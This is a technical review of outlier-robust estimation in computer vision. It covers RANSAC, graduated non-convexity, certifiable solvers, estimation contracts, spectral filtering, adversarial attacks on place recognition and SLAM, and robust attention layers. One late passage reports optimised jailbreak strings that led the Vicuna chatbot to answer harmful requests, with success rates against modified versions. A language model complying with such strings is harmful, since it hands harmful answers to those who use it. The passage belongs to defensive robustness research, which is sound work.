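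Part of GNC's advantage in that second result comes from the test's limit of 100 RANSAC trials. By the trial formula, RANSAC with samples of four needed 178 trials at 60% outliers and 567 at 70%. With only 100 trials at 70%, it had a 56% chance of drawing even one clean sample. GNC's speed advantage is easier to believe, since its number of iterations stays nearly constant as β rises, while RANSAC's grows steeply. Following the minimum while the penalty changes shape usually works, but, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, GNC is not guaranteed to end at the best solution.

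### What a certifiable solver proves

Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, explains that no fast algorithm can guarantee finding the largest set of inliers or minimising the truncated quadratic on every input, or even guarantee a good approximation in the worst case. A certifiable solver instead computes an answer and then tries to prove that it is the global minimum.

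The proof uses a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and some extra ones. The extra solutions can only lower the minimum, so it can't be higher than the original's. Suppose a solver finds a transformation with a total penalty of 412. If the minimum of the relaxed problem is also 412, no transformation can do better. If it is 300, the transformation may or may not be the best. A relaxation whose minimum equals the original's is called tight. Carlone reports that relaxations of the truncated quadratic are often tight in experiments with reasonable noise and outlier levels, though the theory explaining this is incomplete. Relaxations are also slow to solve. A specialised solver of this kind outperformed every other method in the rabbit test, but it took more than five minutes on large problems.

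In *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) certify a smaller part of the problem in exchange for a faster, more general method. They work on robot mapping, where the unknowns are the robot's positions along its path and the outliers are places mistakenly recognized as ones it has visited before. A factor graph represents such a problem as a network with a node for each unknown and a node for each measurement. Each measurement node is linked to the unknowns that the measurement depends on. Most measurements involve only two positions, so the network is sparse and ordinary mapping software can process it quickly.

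The method runs GNC, but in each round it solves the weighted least-squares problem with a certifiable solver. The solver gives every unknown some extra dimensions, runs a fast local search, and then builds a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue shows whether the result is the minimum of the relaxed problem. If the eigenvalue is negative, the matching eigenvector gives a direction that lowers the objective, and the solver adds another dimension and continues. This solver works directly from the factor graph, so a specialist doesn't have to derive matrices for each kind of problem, as earlier certifiable solvers required.

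The tests used two mapping datasets, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the place recognitions or landmark sightings replaced by random ones, and ten runs per setting. On the easier dataset, ordinary GNC did about as well on average as the certifiable version if it started from a good initial path, but its results varied more. On the harder one, which also includes landmarks, the certifiable version was more accurate in every condition. It was slower on both datasets. The gap between the solution and the proven bound closed only in the last rounds, after the weights had separated the outliers from the rest.

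These certificates prove only that the path is the best for the current weights, not that GNC chose the right weights. A certificate for the full truncated quadratic would prove both, but not that the answer matches the scene. Carlone gives the example of a large moving object in front of a robot's camera. In the running task, suppose 40 matches lie on the building, 45 lie on the side of a passing bus and 15 are random. With c = 3 and noise ignored, the building's transformation leaves 60 matches unexplained, for a loss of 60 × 9 = 540, while the bus's leaves 55, for a loss of 495. The bus's transformation is the global minimum, and a certifiable solver would correctly prove it. An attacker can cause the same outcome by making false matches agree with each other.

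### Where learning already enters

Learned networks now supply and score matches before the geometric fit. SuperPoint finds distinctive points, LightGlue pairs them, and RoMa predicts a match for nearly every pixel. Scoring networks take the four coordinates of each match, two from each image, and output the probability that the match is an inlier. *MGCA-Net* (2025) traces this approach to PointCN, a 2018 network that treated match rejection as a yes-or-no classification. *LLHA-Net* (2025) uses these probabilities in a weighted fit of the essential matrix. That fit resembles a single IRLS step, except that the weights come from patterns learned in training instead of from residuals.

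A filter that keeps 36 of the 40 correct matches and 12 of the 60 false ones lowers β from 0.6 to 0.25 and the number of RANSAC trials from 178 to 13. Barath notes that running RANSAC on the filtered matches consistently improves accuracy, and the survey *Cross-View Feature Matching* (2026) still treats it as the standard estimator after matching.

Newer filters have produced moderate measured gains. *CorrMoE* (2025) scored 2.28 points higher than BCLNet, a recent competitor, on camera-pose estimation with a 5-degree error limit, tested on a large collection of tourist photographs. Better matches appear to help more. *Deep Learning Reforms Image Matching* (2025) tested homography estimation on HPatches, a standard benchmark, with plain RANSAC as the final step. A hand-designed detector followed by a learned filter was accurate to within 3 pixels 65.9% of the time, compared with 83.6% for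 DKM, a network that matches almost every pixel. The survey also covers learned versions of RANSAC but excluded them from this test because they had been trained for camera-pose problems, not homographies.

That restriction illustrates Meer's objection that a learned network is reliable only on inputs like its training data, whereas a classical estimator needs no training. A learned filter therefore adds a component that can fail under distribution shift, and RANSAC cannot recover the correct matches that the filter discards. Barath left learned filters out of SupeRANSAC so that it would work on new data without retraining.

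Robust estimation methods have also been applied to training networks. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, adapted Black and Rangarajan's equivalence so that the weight multiplies a sample's loss instead of a squared residual. They recovered a recognisable 3D scene after corrupting 80% of the training pixels.

### How much the estimator matters

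Barath ran the estimators on 39,592 image pairs from six datasets, with 1,000 trials each. Each score below is the share of pairs with a camera-pose error under a given limit, averaged over all limits from 0 to 10 degrees, so 1 is perfect. OpenCV is a widely used vision library, LO-RANSAC refits promising candidates to their inliers, and MAGSAC++ averages each candidate's score over a range of thresholds.

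| Estimator | Homography, LightGlue | Homography, RoMa | Fundamental matrix, LightGlue | Fundamental matrix, RoMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANSAC (OpenCV) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Least median of squares (OpenCV) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| MAGSAC++ (OpenCV) | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| LO-RANSAC (PoseLib) | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| SupeRANSAC | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

For homographies, the matches matter far more than the estimator. Switching from LightGlue to RoMa under plain RANSAC adds 0.18, while replacing plain RANSAC with SupeRANSAC on the LightGlue matches adds 0.04. For fundamental matrices, the same two changes add 0.19 and 0.21. The estimators' ranking also depends on the task, with PoseLib's LO-RANSAC second for fundamental matrices but below plain RANSAC for homographies. Barath designed SupeRANSAC, the top-ranked estimator, so independent tests might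 find smaller margins. None of the outliers in these datasets came from an attacker.

### The practitioner's choices

The threshold causes the most trouble. If correct matches have noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel in each direction, a threshold of 3 pixels accepts 99% of them. A threshold of 1 pixel accepts 39%, about 16 of the 40. The program then estimates the corrupted fraction as 0.84 and computes that it needs about 7,000 trials. So a low inlier count and a long running time together suggest that the threshold is too tight. If it is too loose, the inlier count keeps rising as the threshold grows, and the transformation is slightly wrong everywhere.

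How loose the threshold can be depends on the model. A homography predicts a point, and in a 640 by 480 pixel image a random false match lands within 3 pixels of it about once in 11,000 cases. A fundamental matrix predicts only a line, and a random match falls within 3 pixels of a horizontal line about once in 80 cases. *Less Biased Noise Scale Estimation for Threshold-Robust RANSAC* (2025) found that the best fixed threshold also seems to be lower for fundamental than for essential matrices, so a value tuned on one problem may not suit another. Meer warns against resizing the images without changing the threshold. Estimating the noise from the median residual avoids hand-tuning, but it works only if more than half of the matches are correct.

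The model determines the sample size, so the smallest model that fits the scene needs the fewest trials. If the lens parameters are known, an essential matrix needs 448 trials at β = 0.6, compared with 2,809 for a fundamental matrix. Inliers concentrated on one wall or the ground are a sign that the model is too simple, as when someone fits a homography to a scene with depth. A fundamental matrix is too general for a flat scene, where many matrices fit the matches equally well and repeated runs return different camera positions.

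Huber is a reasonable penalty when outliers are few and the initial guess is poor. If the estimate drifts as more false matches arrive on one side, a penalty that flattens completely is better, with RANSAC or GNC supplying the initial guess. Signs of a bad initial guess are a fit with very few matches at full weight, or a result that changes with the guess.

A camera at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and this time budget limits everything else. In Barath's homography test, OpenCV's RANSAC took 6 milliseconds per image pair on the LightGlue matches and SupeRANSAC took 30, but SupeRANSAC took 341 on the more numerous RoMa matches. When a program stops early for lack of time, most frames are right but an occasional one is wildly wrong. Running the same image pair several times with different random numbers reveals the problem, because the answers should nearly coincide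 when each run has enough trials.

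## What the estimators guarantee when an attacker chooses the outliers

RANSAC and the truncated quadratic both in effect choose the transformation that the most matches agree with. Accidental false matches tend to support different transformations. In the running task, with 40 correct matches and 60 false ones, the true homography therefore has 40 agreeing matches, while the best-supported wrong one has four or, rarely, five.

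An attacker can make the false matches agree with each other. If 41 of the 60 fit the same false homography, such as the true one shifted 50 pixels to the left, RANSAC chooses it because the true homography fits only 40 matches. The truncated quadratic gives the same result, as it did for the matches on the passing bus. Running RANSAC for longer doesn't help. Four randomly drawn matches all come from the attacker's 41 with probability 2.6%, so 178 trials find the false homography with 99% probability, and more trials raise that probability.

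The attacker's false matches must agree with each other and outnumber the correct ones, but they needn't be a majority of all the matches. If 30 of the 100 matches are false by accident and he corrupts 36 of the other 70, his 36 outnumber the 34 correct matches that remain. Accidental errors therefore reduce the number of matches he has to corrupt. Outliers that agree with each other are called coherent. The moving false wall in the LiDAR attack by Nagata and colleagues is a physical example.

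### Estimation contracts

Carlone uses the term "estimation contract" for a set of conditions under which an algorithm's estimate is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The unknown x is, for example, a rotation or a camera pose. There are n measurements, and a share 1 − β of them satisfy

yᵢ = Aᵢᵀx + noise,

where the matrix Aᵢ is known and the noise is at most c. The other measurements can have any values, including values an attacker chose after seeing the rest. The contracts therefore place conditions only on the inliers.

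The simplest contract covers the problem RANSAC tries to solve, finding the x that fits the most measurements to within c. If m is the smallest number of measurements that determine x, the contract requires at least (n + m)/2 inliers and requires every set of m inliers to determine x.

The counting part of the argument also works for the homography. With n = 100 and m = 4, it requires 52 correct matches. A false homography can fit at most three of them, because fitting a fourth would make it the true one. It can therefore fit at most 48 + 3 = 51 matches, fewer than the 52 that fit the true homography. With only 51 correct matches, a false homography could fit 49 + 3 = 52 and be chosen instead of the true one.

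With noise, the winning x still shares at least m inliers with the truth. On each of those, both the estimate and the truth lie within c of the measurement, so their predictions differ by at most 2c. Carlone turns this into a bound on the estimate itself:

error ≤ 2√k · c / σ,

where k is the number of shared inliers used in the bound. The number σ is the smallest singular value of their combined matrices, which is close to zero when those inliers hardly constrain some part of x.

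Having enough inliers does not guarantee a correct estimate if some of them are redundant. Carlone fits a plane to 15 points, nine of them correct and six false. Three points determine a plane, so the contract requires (15 + 3)/2 = 9 inliers, which the correct points satisfy. But four of the correct points lie on a single line, and the six false points lie on another plane that passes through that line. The false plane therefore fits ten points and the correct plane only nine, so an estimator that maximizes the number of inliers chooses the false plane. In a photograph, an attacker could exploit matches along the edge of a roof in the same way.

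The truncated quadratic needs more inliers because it also counts ordinary noise against the true solution. Carlone's condition adds γ/c² to the required number of inliers, where γ is the sum of the inliers' squared residuals at the true x. If correct matches have noise of 1 pixel in each direction, their mean squared residual is 2. With c = 3, the required number rises from 52 to 67 out of 100.

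These contracts apply only to the optimal solution, which no fast algorithm can always find. A designer can use them when a certifiable solver proves its answer optimal. Carlone also derives contracts for the relaxed problem that hold whether or not the relaxation is tight. These contracts depend on how strongly each inlier responds when x changes in a direction v, which he writes as ‖Aᵢᵀv‖.

One of these conditions, hypercontractivity, limits the high powers of the response relative to its mean square. In effect, no small group of inliers may carry most of the information about any direction, since an attacker could replace that group. The resulting theorem requires

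β < (1 / (C · 2³ᵏ⁻¹))^(1/(k−1)),

where k is at least 4 and C depends on the data but is never below 1. For k = 4 the limit is 7.9% at best, and for any k it stays below one in eight. The computation is also impractical. With 100 variables, the relaxation uses a matrix with about 4.6 million rows.

The other condition, anti-concentration, requires that few inliers have almost no response in any direction, so that a wrong x shows up in most of them. It gives a direct bound for any β below one half:

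error ≤ M · ((1 − β)η/2 + 2β/(1 − β)),

where M is the largest possible length of x and η is a small number that depends on how strictly the inliers meet the condition. For a rotation, written as the nine entries of its matrix, M is √3. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.39, which is the distance between two rotations 16 degrees apart. Many robots would need much better than that. As β approaches one half, the bound approaches 2M, which holds for any two possible values of x and says nothing.

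| Condition | What it requires | Can a designer check it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough inliers | At least (n + m)/2 correct measurements | No. A large agreeing group may be the attacker's |
| No redundant sets | Any m inliers determine x | Partly, by testing subsets of the measurements the solver selected |
| Optimal solution | The solver found the best x | Yes, if a certifiable solver closes the gap |
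| Hypercontractivity | No few inliers dominate any direction | In polynomial time, but only if the inliers are known |
| Anti-concentration | Few inliers are blind to any direction | The same, and fewer real datasets satisfy it |

The subset test is fast when the subsets are small, since 70 selected matches give 916,895 sets of four. Larger sets give tighter bounds, but there are more than 10¹⁹ sets of 40. The last two conditions are more useful for analysing recorded data with known answers than for deciding whether to trust a particular frame. Carlone reports that real data often satisfy hypercontractivity, and that fast relaxations perform far better in experiments than his theorems guarantee.

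### When most of the evidence is false

When an attacker controls half the data or more, no estimator that returns a single answer can guarantee its accuracy. Stewart's argument about majorities implies this for fractions above one half, and Bahng and Zhang's lecture notes *Robust Statistics* (2026) show it for exactly half. The attacker can turn data from either of two sources with different means into the same even mixture, so the algorithm cannot determine which mean is the true one. RANSAC's success with 60% false matches does not contradict this, because those matches were scattered.

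An algorithm can still return a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable estimation, or list-decodable regression when the unknown is a model such as a line or a pose. Bahng and Zhang show that the list for a mean must have a length of a constant times 1/(1 − β), roughly because each candidate needs to fit as many data points as the truth does. If 40 of 100 matches are correct, there can be at most two separate groups of 40. If only 10 are correct (β = 0.9), there can be ten groups of 10.

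Choosing from the list then requires other information. Bahng and Zhang note that a single sample known to be clean can be enough, even if it is too noisy to give a good estimate by itself. A vehicle's inertial sensors could provide this information for a list of camera motions, since a rough measurement of acceleration can separate two very different candidates. The whole list may also be useful. In Carlone's experiments, a relaxed version of list-decodable regression recovered all the true rotations when different groups of measurements came from different rotations. A robot facing a large moving bus could similarly recover both its own motion and the bus's.

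### Why hundreds of dimensions help the attacker

Point matches have a few coordinates, but a feature in a common size of vision transformer has 768. Suppose clean features follow a Gaussian distribution around the true mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The deviations in 768 coordinates add up, so a typical clean feature lies √768 ≈ 27.7 from the mean. An attacker can place false features at the same distance without making them look unusual.

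Suppose an attacker replaces 10% of the features with false ones, each equal to the true mean plus 1 in every coordinate. Each false feature is only one standard deviation off in any coordinate and lies 27.7 from the true mean, about as far as a typical genuine feature, so a filter that removes distant features would not single it out. The mean of all the features moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, for a total error of 0.1 × 27.7 = 2.8.

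The coordinate-wise median does worse. In each coordinate, the new median is the value that exceeds 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% of the clean features, which is 0.14. The median keeps the error small in each coordinate, but the attacker can shift all 768 coordinates at once, so the total error is 0.14 × √768 = 3.9. Both errors are of order β√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

### Spectral filtering

The false features in this attack all lie in the same direction, and a spectral filter looks for such directions. It belongs to the same family as the reweighting method in Vepakomma's notes, but it removes features outright. Bahng and Zhang describe the following loop:

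1. Compute the mean of the remaining features and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each feature lies from the mean along v, remove the features that lie farthest, and return to step 1.

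In the example, the variance along the attacker's direction is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 768 ≈ 70, compared with 1 for clean data. Along that direction, the false features lie 24.9 from the shifted mean, and the clean ones lie about 2.8 away on the other side. One round removes all the false features. In general, the false features must account for the excess variance, so with a suitable threshold each round removes at least about as many false features as clean ones. This limits how many clean features the loop loses.

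An attacker who knows the filter will move his features closer to the clean data. If he places them at distance t in one direction, they add about βt² to the variance and move the mean by about βt. The largest t he can use without being filtered out depends on what the designer knows about clean data. If the designer knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the filter has to tolerate an added variance of about 1. The attacker can then choose t = 1/√β and cause an error of order √β.

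No algorithm can do better with so little information. Suppose nine-tenths of the values are 0 and one-tenth are 3.16. These values could all be clean, with a variance of 0.9 and a true mean of 0.32, or an attacker could have planted the 3.16s, in which case the true mean is 0. No algorithm can determine which mean is correct, because the data are identical in both cases.

For Gaussian data with known covariance, the filter can use a tighter limit. The limit must still allow for natural extremes, because the most extreme share β of clean data contributes about β ln(1/β) to the variance. The attacker can therefore place outliers at a distance t of order √ln(1/β), which causes an error of order β√ln(1/β). Bahng and Zhang state a smaller error for Gaussian data, of order β, but at β = 0.1 the two differ only by a factor of 1.5.

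| Method | Order of the error | Value for d = 768, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | β√d | 2.8 |
| Spectral filter, bounded variance only | √β | 0.32 |
| Spectral filter, Gaussian with known covariance | β√ln(1/β) | 0.15 |

These values omit constant factors, which is why the median's actual error of 3.9 in the example exceeds 2.8. Spectral filtering is attractive mainly because of the roughly 18-fold difference between the first and last rows.

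The advantage is less certain when β is large. In *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024) explain that standard filters assume a small β and that their conditions may fail near one half. Modified filters work for β up to one half, but their error is at best of order √β/(1 − 2β). Chen and colleagues use a convex relaxation of the kind Carlone uses to reach √(β/(1 − 2β)), the best possible order. At β = 0.45, the two formulas give 6.7 and 2.1. The relaxation runs in polynomial time but may still be too slow for a network layer.

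### Too few tokens

All these bounds include a term of order √(d/n) for ordinary sampling noise, where n is the number of features. Chen and colleagues point out that this term is unavoidable even without corruption. Reducing it to β requires n = d/β² = 768/0.01 = 76,800 features. A typical image supplies 196 tokens, which makes the term about 2.0, thirteen times the error that the filter is supposed to achieve. 196 tokens would be enough only if the features had about two dimensions.

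With so few tokens, the filter's test also becomes less sensitive. Even if all 196 are clean, their largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(768/196))² ≈ 8.9 instead of 1, so the limit has to be higher than that. The filter would still catch the crude attack, with its variance of 70, but a more careful attacker could add much more variance without being detected. Tokens from one image are also not independent draws from a single Gaussian. Sky tokens resemble each other and differ from road tokens, so a clean image can have large variance in some directions.

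The theory fits large collections better, such as training sets, which can easily contain 76,800 images. Bahng and Zhang describe a defence called spectral signatures, which computes a feature for every training image and flags the images that stand out along the directions of greatest variance. But the defence fails if the planted images change the features the network learns, because clean and planted images may then no longer be separable.

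As with the median of single numbers, more data reduces only the sampling noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) proves a similar limit for fitting a smooth curve to noisy points. A standard smoothing method recovers the curve if the corrupted share shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows, but no method's error is guaranteed to vanish if that share stays constant.

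### Attacks on place recognition

Visual place recognition systems estimate a robot's position from a camera image. A learned network turns the image (the query) into one long feature vector, which the system compares with stored vectors from reference images taken at known positions. It then returns the position of the nearest one. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three such networks, using recordings from an office and a university campus. The attacks changed the query's feature vector directly, so these tests don't show whether a sticker or a changed image could produce the same vectors.

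They overwrote part of the vector with a single random value, different random values, values from an earlier query, or values from a randomly chosen reference image. When they overwrote 40% of the vector, random values had little effect. Values from an earlier query did about as much damage as random values or slightly more, and values from a reference image did by far the most. It made little difference whether the changed entries were scattered or in one block.

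A simplified calculation shows that copying entries from one false reference is more damaging than overwriting the same number with random values. Suppose the query equals the correct reference vector, and unrelated vectors have an average squared difference of 2 per entry. Overwriting 40% of the entries with random values puts the query at an average distance of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from the correct reference and 2 from every other one, so the correct place is still the closest match by a wide margin. If the 40% come from one false reference, the distance to that reference falls to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while the distance to the correct one stays at 0.8. At 50% the two references tie. Real queries never match their references exactly, so some will be matched to the false reference before 50% of their entries are replaced.

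The measurements are consistent with this. With attack types mixed at random, errors rose sharply when the altered share went from 40% to 50%. Malone and colleagues also suggest that the jump may occur because original values are no longer in the majority. Reference-based attacks did more damage in the office, where corridors already look alike.

They then simulated a robot that could change its speed to avoid attacks. It faced a 10% chance of attack at the safe speed and 70% at the other speed, and the safe speed changed along the route without warning. A detector that caught 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of clean queries reduced the mean position error by about half. For the SALAD network in the office, the mean error fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres, but the largest error stayed at 35.32 metres. The detector was simulated by a random number generator with those rates, so the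 result shows how accurate a detector would have to be but doesn't show that such a detector exists.

In a separate test, Malone and colleagues changed the images themselves with a single-step version of PGD. They computed the changes on the MixVPR network, using the true positions, and applied them to 3,876 street images. The share of queries located within 3 metres fell from 86.2% to 24.5% for MixVPR. The changed images had less effect on the other networks, and SALAD's share fell from 84.8% to 67.9%.

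Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, attacked systems that compress the feature vector to save memory. The compression splits the vector into parts and replaces each part with the nearest entry in a short list, so a small change that crosses the boundary between two entries can change the stored code completely. Their white-box attack, limited to 8/255 per pixel, is designed to push features across these boundaries. On 250,000 images of Pittsburgh, with a ResNet18 network and 32-bit codes, it reduced the share of queries located within 25 metres from 85.2% to 47.1%, compared with 59.6% under ordinary PGD. The attack was somewhat less effective against 64-bit codes, where the share fell from 87.5% to 54.8%.

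Li and Shang also ran the attack on a wheeled robot and a drone outdoors, where it increased the position error. They inserted the changes into the robot's software once per second, so an attacker would first have to break into the computer.

Neither place-recognition study describes rejecting outliers after finding the nearest reference. Many localisation systems do this by matching points between the query and the retrieved image and fitting a transformation with RANSAC. This step might catch an attack that changes only the feature vector, because the query image and the wrongly retrieved one would share few consistent matches. It would be less reliable if the attacker changed the image, because the point detector would also receive the altered pixels.

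### An attack on a system with outlier rejection

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) builds a map from a moving camera and tracks the camera's position within it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM. This system detects points with a neural network, then uses another program, ORB-SLAM2, to match them and estimate the camera's path. ORB-SLAM2 fits camera positions with a Huber penalty and discards matches with large residuals, but Gkeka and colleagues did not measure how much these steps helped.

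Dense perturbations, computed with the single-step method on an unrelated image classifier, were added to every frame of five indoor recordings. Perturbation strength is the largest change to any pixel, so a strength of 0.05 is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A frame is untracked if the system found no camera position for it.

| Recording | Mean error, no attack | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.10 | Untracked frames, no attack | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.10 |
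|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full turn in a room | 0.21 m | 0.30 m | 0.39 m | 0% | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| Floor | 0.33 m | 0.35 m | 0.47 m | 14.0% | 14.7% | 26.8% |
| Desk | 0.02 m | 0.03 m | 0.04 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two desks, faster camera | 0.04 m | 0.06 m | 0.07 m | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Whole room | 0.16 m | 0.52 m | 0.63 m | 0% | 0% | 38.5% |

The effect depended heavily on the scene. Small movements around a desk with many objects left plenty of usable points, and the system never lost track even at a strength of 0.30. During the full turn, it lost track in three-quarters of the frames at 0.05. The whole-room result at 0.05 is arguably more dangerous, because the mean error more than tripled while the system still reported a position for every frame.

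Gkeka and colleagues attribute the failures to noise that differs from frame to frame and moves the detected points irregularly, which creates false matches. These matches are probably scattered, since the attack was not designed to make them agree on a false motion. Outlier rejection works best against scattered matches, but it still needs enough correct ones. When Gkeka and colleagues instead attacked the depth images, which give the distance to each point, the system could not estimate any camera positions.

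They also ran the colour-image attack on DXSLAM, another system with a learned point detector. At a strength of 0.05, the attack raised the share of untracked frames in the full turn from 9.3% to 95.7%. But DXSLAM was unreliable even without an attack. It lost 51.7% of the whole-room frames without one and only 15.8% with one at that strength, so its results are weak evidence of how the attack affects a system that normally works.

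## Robust averaging inside neural networks

The camera-tracking system GCN-SLAM discards bad matches only after its neural network has detected the points. A more direct approach is to replace the averages inside the network with robust estimates, so that corrupted evidence has less influence on the features. Attention is the obvious place to start because its output is a weighted mean.

### Attention as a least-squares fit

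An output token is z = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where the vⱼ are the value vectors and the attention weights aⱼ add up to 1. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, point out that this sum is also the z that minimises

Σ aⱼ‖vⱼ − z‖²,

where ‖vⱼ − z‖ is the distance between the two vectors. The derivative is 2Σ aⱼ(z − vⱼ), and setting it to zero gives z = Σ aⱼvⱼ. Attention therefore shares the weakness of least squares, in which a point's pull grows with its distance. If 196 tokens have equal weights and one of them lies 100 away from the rest, it moves z by 0.5. At a distance of 1,000 it moves z by 5.1.

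Their replacement layer, ProAttention, keeps the attention weights and swaps the square for a robust penalty ρ:

minimise Σ aⱼ ρ(‖vⱼ − z‖).

It solves this problem with IRLS, the repeated weighted averaging used in geometric vision. The first z is the ordinary attention output. Each iteration computes the residuals rⱼ = ‖vⱼ − z‖ and then sets

z ← Σ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼwⱼ, with wⱼ = ρ′(rⱼ)/(2rⱼ).

Of the penalties they tried on images, the minimax concave penalty (MCP) worked best. It equals r − r²/(2γ) up to a threshold γ and stays constant at γ/2 beyond it. Its slope below the threshold is 1 − r/γ, so the weight is half of 1/r − 1/γ. The half cancels in the division, which leaves

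w = max(1/r − 1/γ, 0).

With γ = 4, a token at a distance of 0.5 gets a weight of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and a token at a distance of 1 gets 0.75. A token at a distance of 5 gets 0, because 1/5 − 1/4 is negative.

This works quickly on the nine features from the first example, with one value changed to 15 and equal attention weights. The mean is 6.14. The false value is 8.86 away from the mean and gets a weight of 0, while the other eight are between 0.74 and 1.54 away. One iteration moves the estimate to 5.11, close to the true value of 5.

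Hou and colleagues prove that no iteration can increase the total penalty, but z can still end up far from the clean output because the iterations start from the mean, which the attacker can move. If the false value is 1,000 instead of 15, the mean is 115.6, every feature lies more than 4 away from it, and all nine weights are zero. The median avoids this failure, as does IRLS with the absolute value as its penalty, because its weights of 1/r never reach zero. Normalisation layers keep the vectors in a trained transformer from growing so large, which makes this failure less likely in practice.

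Control over the attention weights is probably a more realistic threat, because ProAttention limits extreme values but takes the attention weights as given. Suppose an attacker's token lies 10 away from a tight group of clean tokens and has attracted 99% of the attention, as the patches in *Give Me Your Attention* are designed to do. ProAttention starts from the ordinary attention average, which is 0.1 from the attacker's token and 9.9 from the clean ones. With γ = 4, reweighting gives the attacker's token a weight of 9.75 and every clean token a weight of 0. The layer then returns exactly the attacker's token, whereas ordinary attention would have mixed in 1% of the clean ones.

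A few iterations of ProAttention add a moderate amount of computation. With N tokens of dimension D, ordinary attention takes about 2N²D operations and ProAttention with K iterations takes (1 + 2K)N²D. Three iterations therefore take 3.5 times as much arithmetic in the attention step. The whole network slows down less because it also does other computation. In a test on BERT, a language model, the running time rose from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds. ProAttention needs no retraining.

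### The image results

Hou and colleagues tested ProAttention in a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 98.74% to 0.26%. In their main results, the modified network, Pro-ViT, scored 33.40% under the same attack and 98.40% on clean images. That would be an unusually strong result for a layer that needs no training.

No single version of the network achieved both figures. The detailed results in the appendix show that each number comes from a different setting:

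| Iterations | γ | Clean | PGD 1/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | – | 98.74% | 34.61% | 1.83% | 0.26% |
| 3 | 2 | 98.40% | 56.41% | 6.19% | 2.95% |
| 3 | 4 | 95.79% | 65.15% | 12.65% | 6.47% |
| 6 | 4 | 92.56% | 77.39% | 43.34% | 28.94% |
| 8 | 4 | 91.36% | 76.16% | 47.22% | 33.40% |
| 9 | 4 | 90.76% | 75.56% | 48.11% | 33.17% |

In the network that reached 33.40%, the layer lowered clean accuracy by 7.4 points, to 91.36%. That network used eight iterations, which multiply the arithmetic in the attention step by 8.5. With the default three iterations, robust accuracy at 8/255 was never above 6.47%. With the Huber penalty, robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 0.07% and 0.18%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's.

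Clean accuracy falls with more iterations, probably because the layer stops computing a mean. For small residuals, MCP behaves like the absolute value, and minimizing the sum of absolute residuals gives a kind of median. The later layers learned to work with means, and each iteration moves their input further from the mean. Hou and colleagues saw the same problem in LLaMA, a much larger language model, where MCP reduced accuracy too much. The Huber penalty, which is quadratic for small residuals, preserved accuracy better.

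On ImageNet, ProAttention raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 30.2% to 65.6% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and from 0% to 13.0% at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.6%. These figures may combine results from several settings.

Neither attack used on images was designed against the new layer. One was FGSM, the single-step version of PGD, and the other was PGD with seven steps, which is short by current standards. The team did run an attack designed for the layer on a language model, and most of the apparent protection disappeared. They put the Huber version into Vicuna, a chatbot, and attacked it with optimised strings of text that make it answer harmful requests. Strings computed on the unmodified chatbot succeeded 91.8% of the time against that chatbot and 21.8% against one modified version. When the attacker computed the strings on that modified version itself, the success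 rate after 20 queries was 78.6%, compared with 87.4% for the unmodified chatbot.

### Outliers in a dense perturbation

The image results are also hard to explain in theory. PGD changes every pixel a little, so there may be no outliers to discard, just as there were none when all nine features moved by 0.5.

The best answer to this objection is that the network may amplify the perturbation unevenly, turning a dense change to the pixels into a partly sparse change to the tokens. Suppose the attack shifts 186 of 196 tokens by 0.1 and the other ten by 3, all in the same direction. The mean then moves by about 0.25. If a shift of 3 stands out from the natural variation, a filter that discards those ten tokens reduces the error to 0.1.

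Hou and colleagues offer evidence that attacked tokens move away from the rest, but only for text. They attacked film reviews and measured the squared distance between the changed tokens and the clean attention output in each of BERT's twelve attention layers. These distances ranged from 6.24 to 8.06 and tended to be larger than those for the original tokens. The attacks replace selected words and leave the others alone, which is the sparse corruption that robust averaging is meant for, so the measurement doesn't show that a dense perturbation of an image produces outlying tokens. Even for text, the unsquared distances of 2.5 to 2.8 are below the threshold of 4, so MCP would give these tokens weights of 0.10 to 0.15 rather than remove them.

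The other possibility is that the layer mainly makes the attacker's gradients less useful. PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. A token with a weight of zero passes no gradient through the averaging step, and weights of 1/r change steeply when r is small. Both effects recur in each iteration of the averaging. An attack could then fail because its gradients are uninformative, even though harmful images still exist within the perturbation limit. Researchers call this gradient masking.

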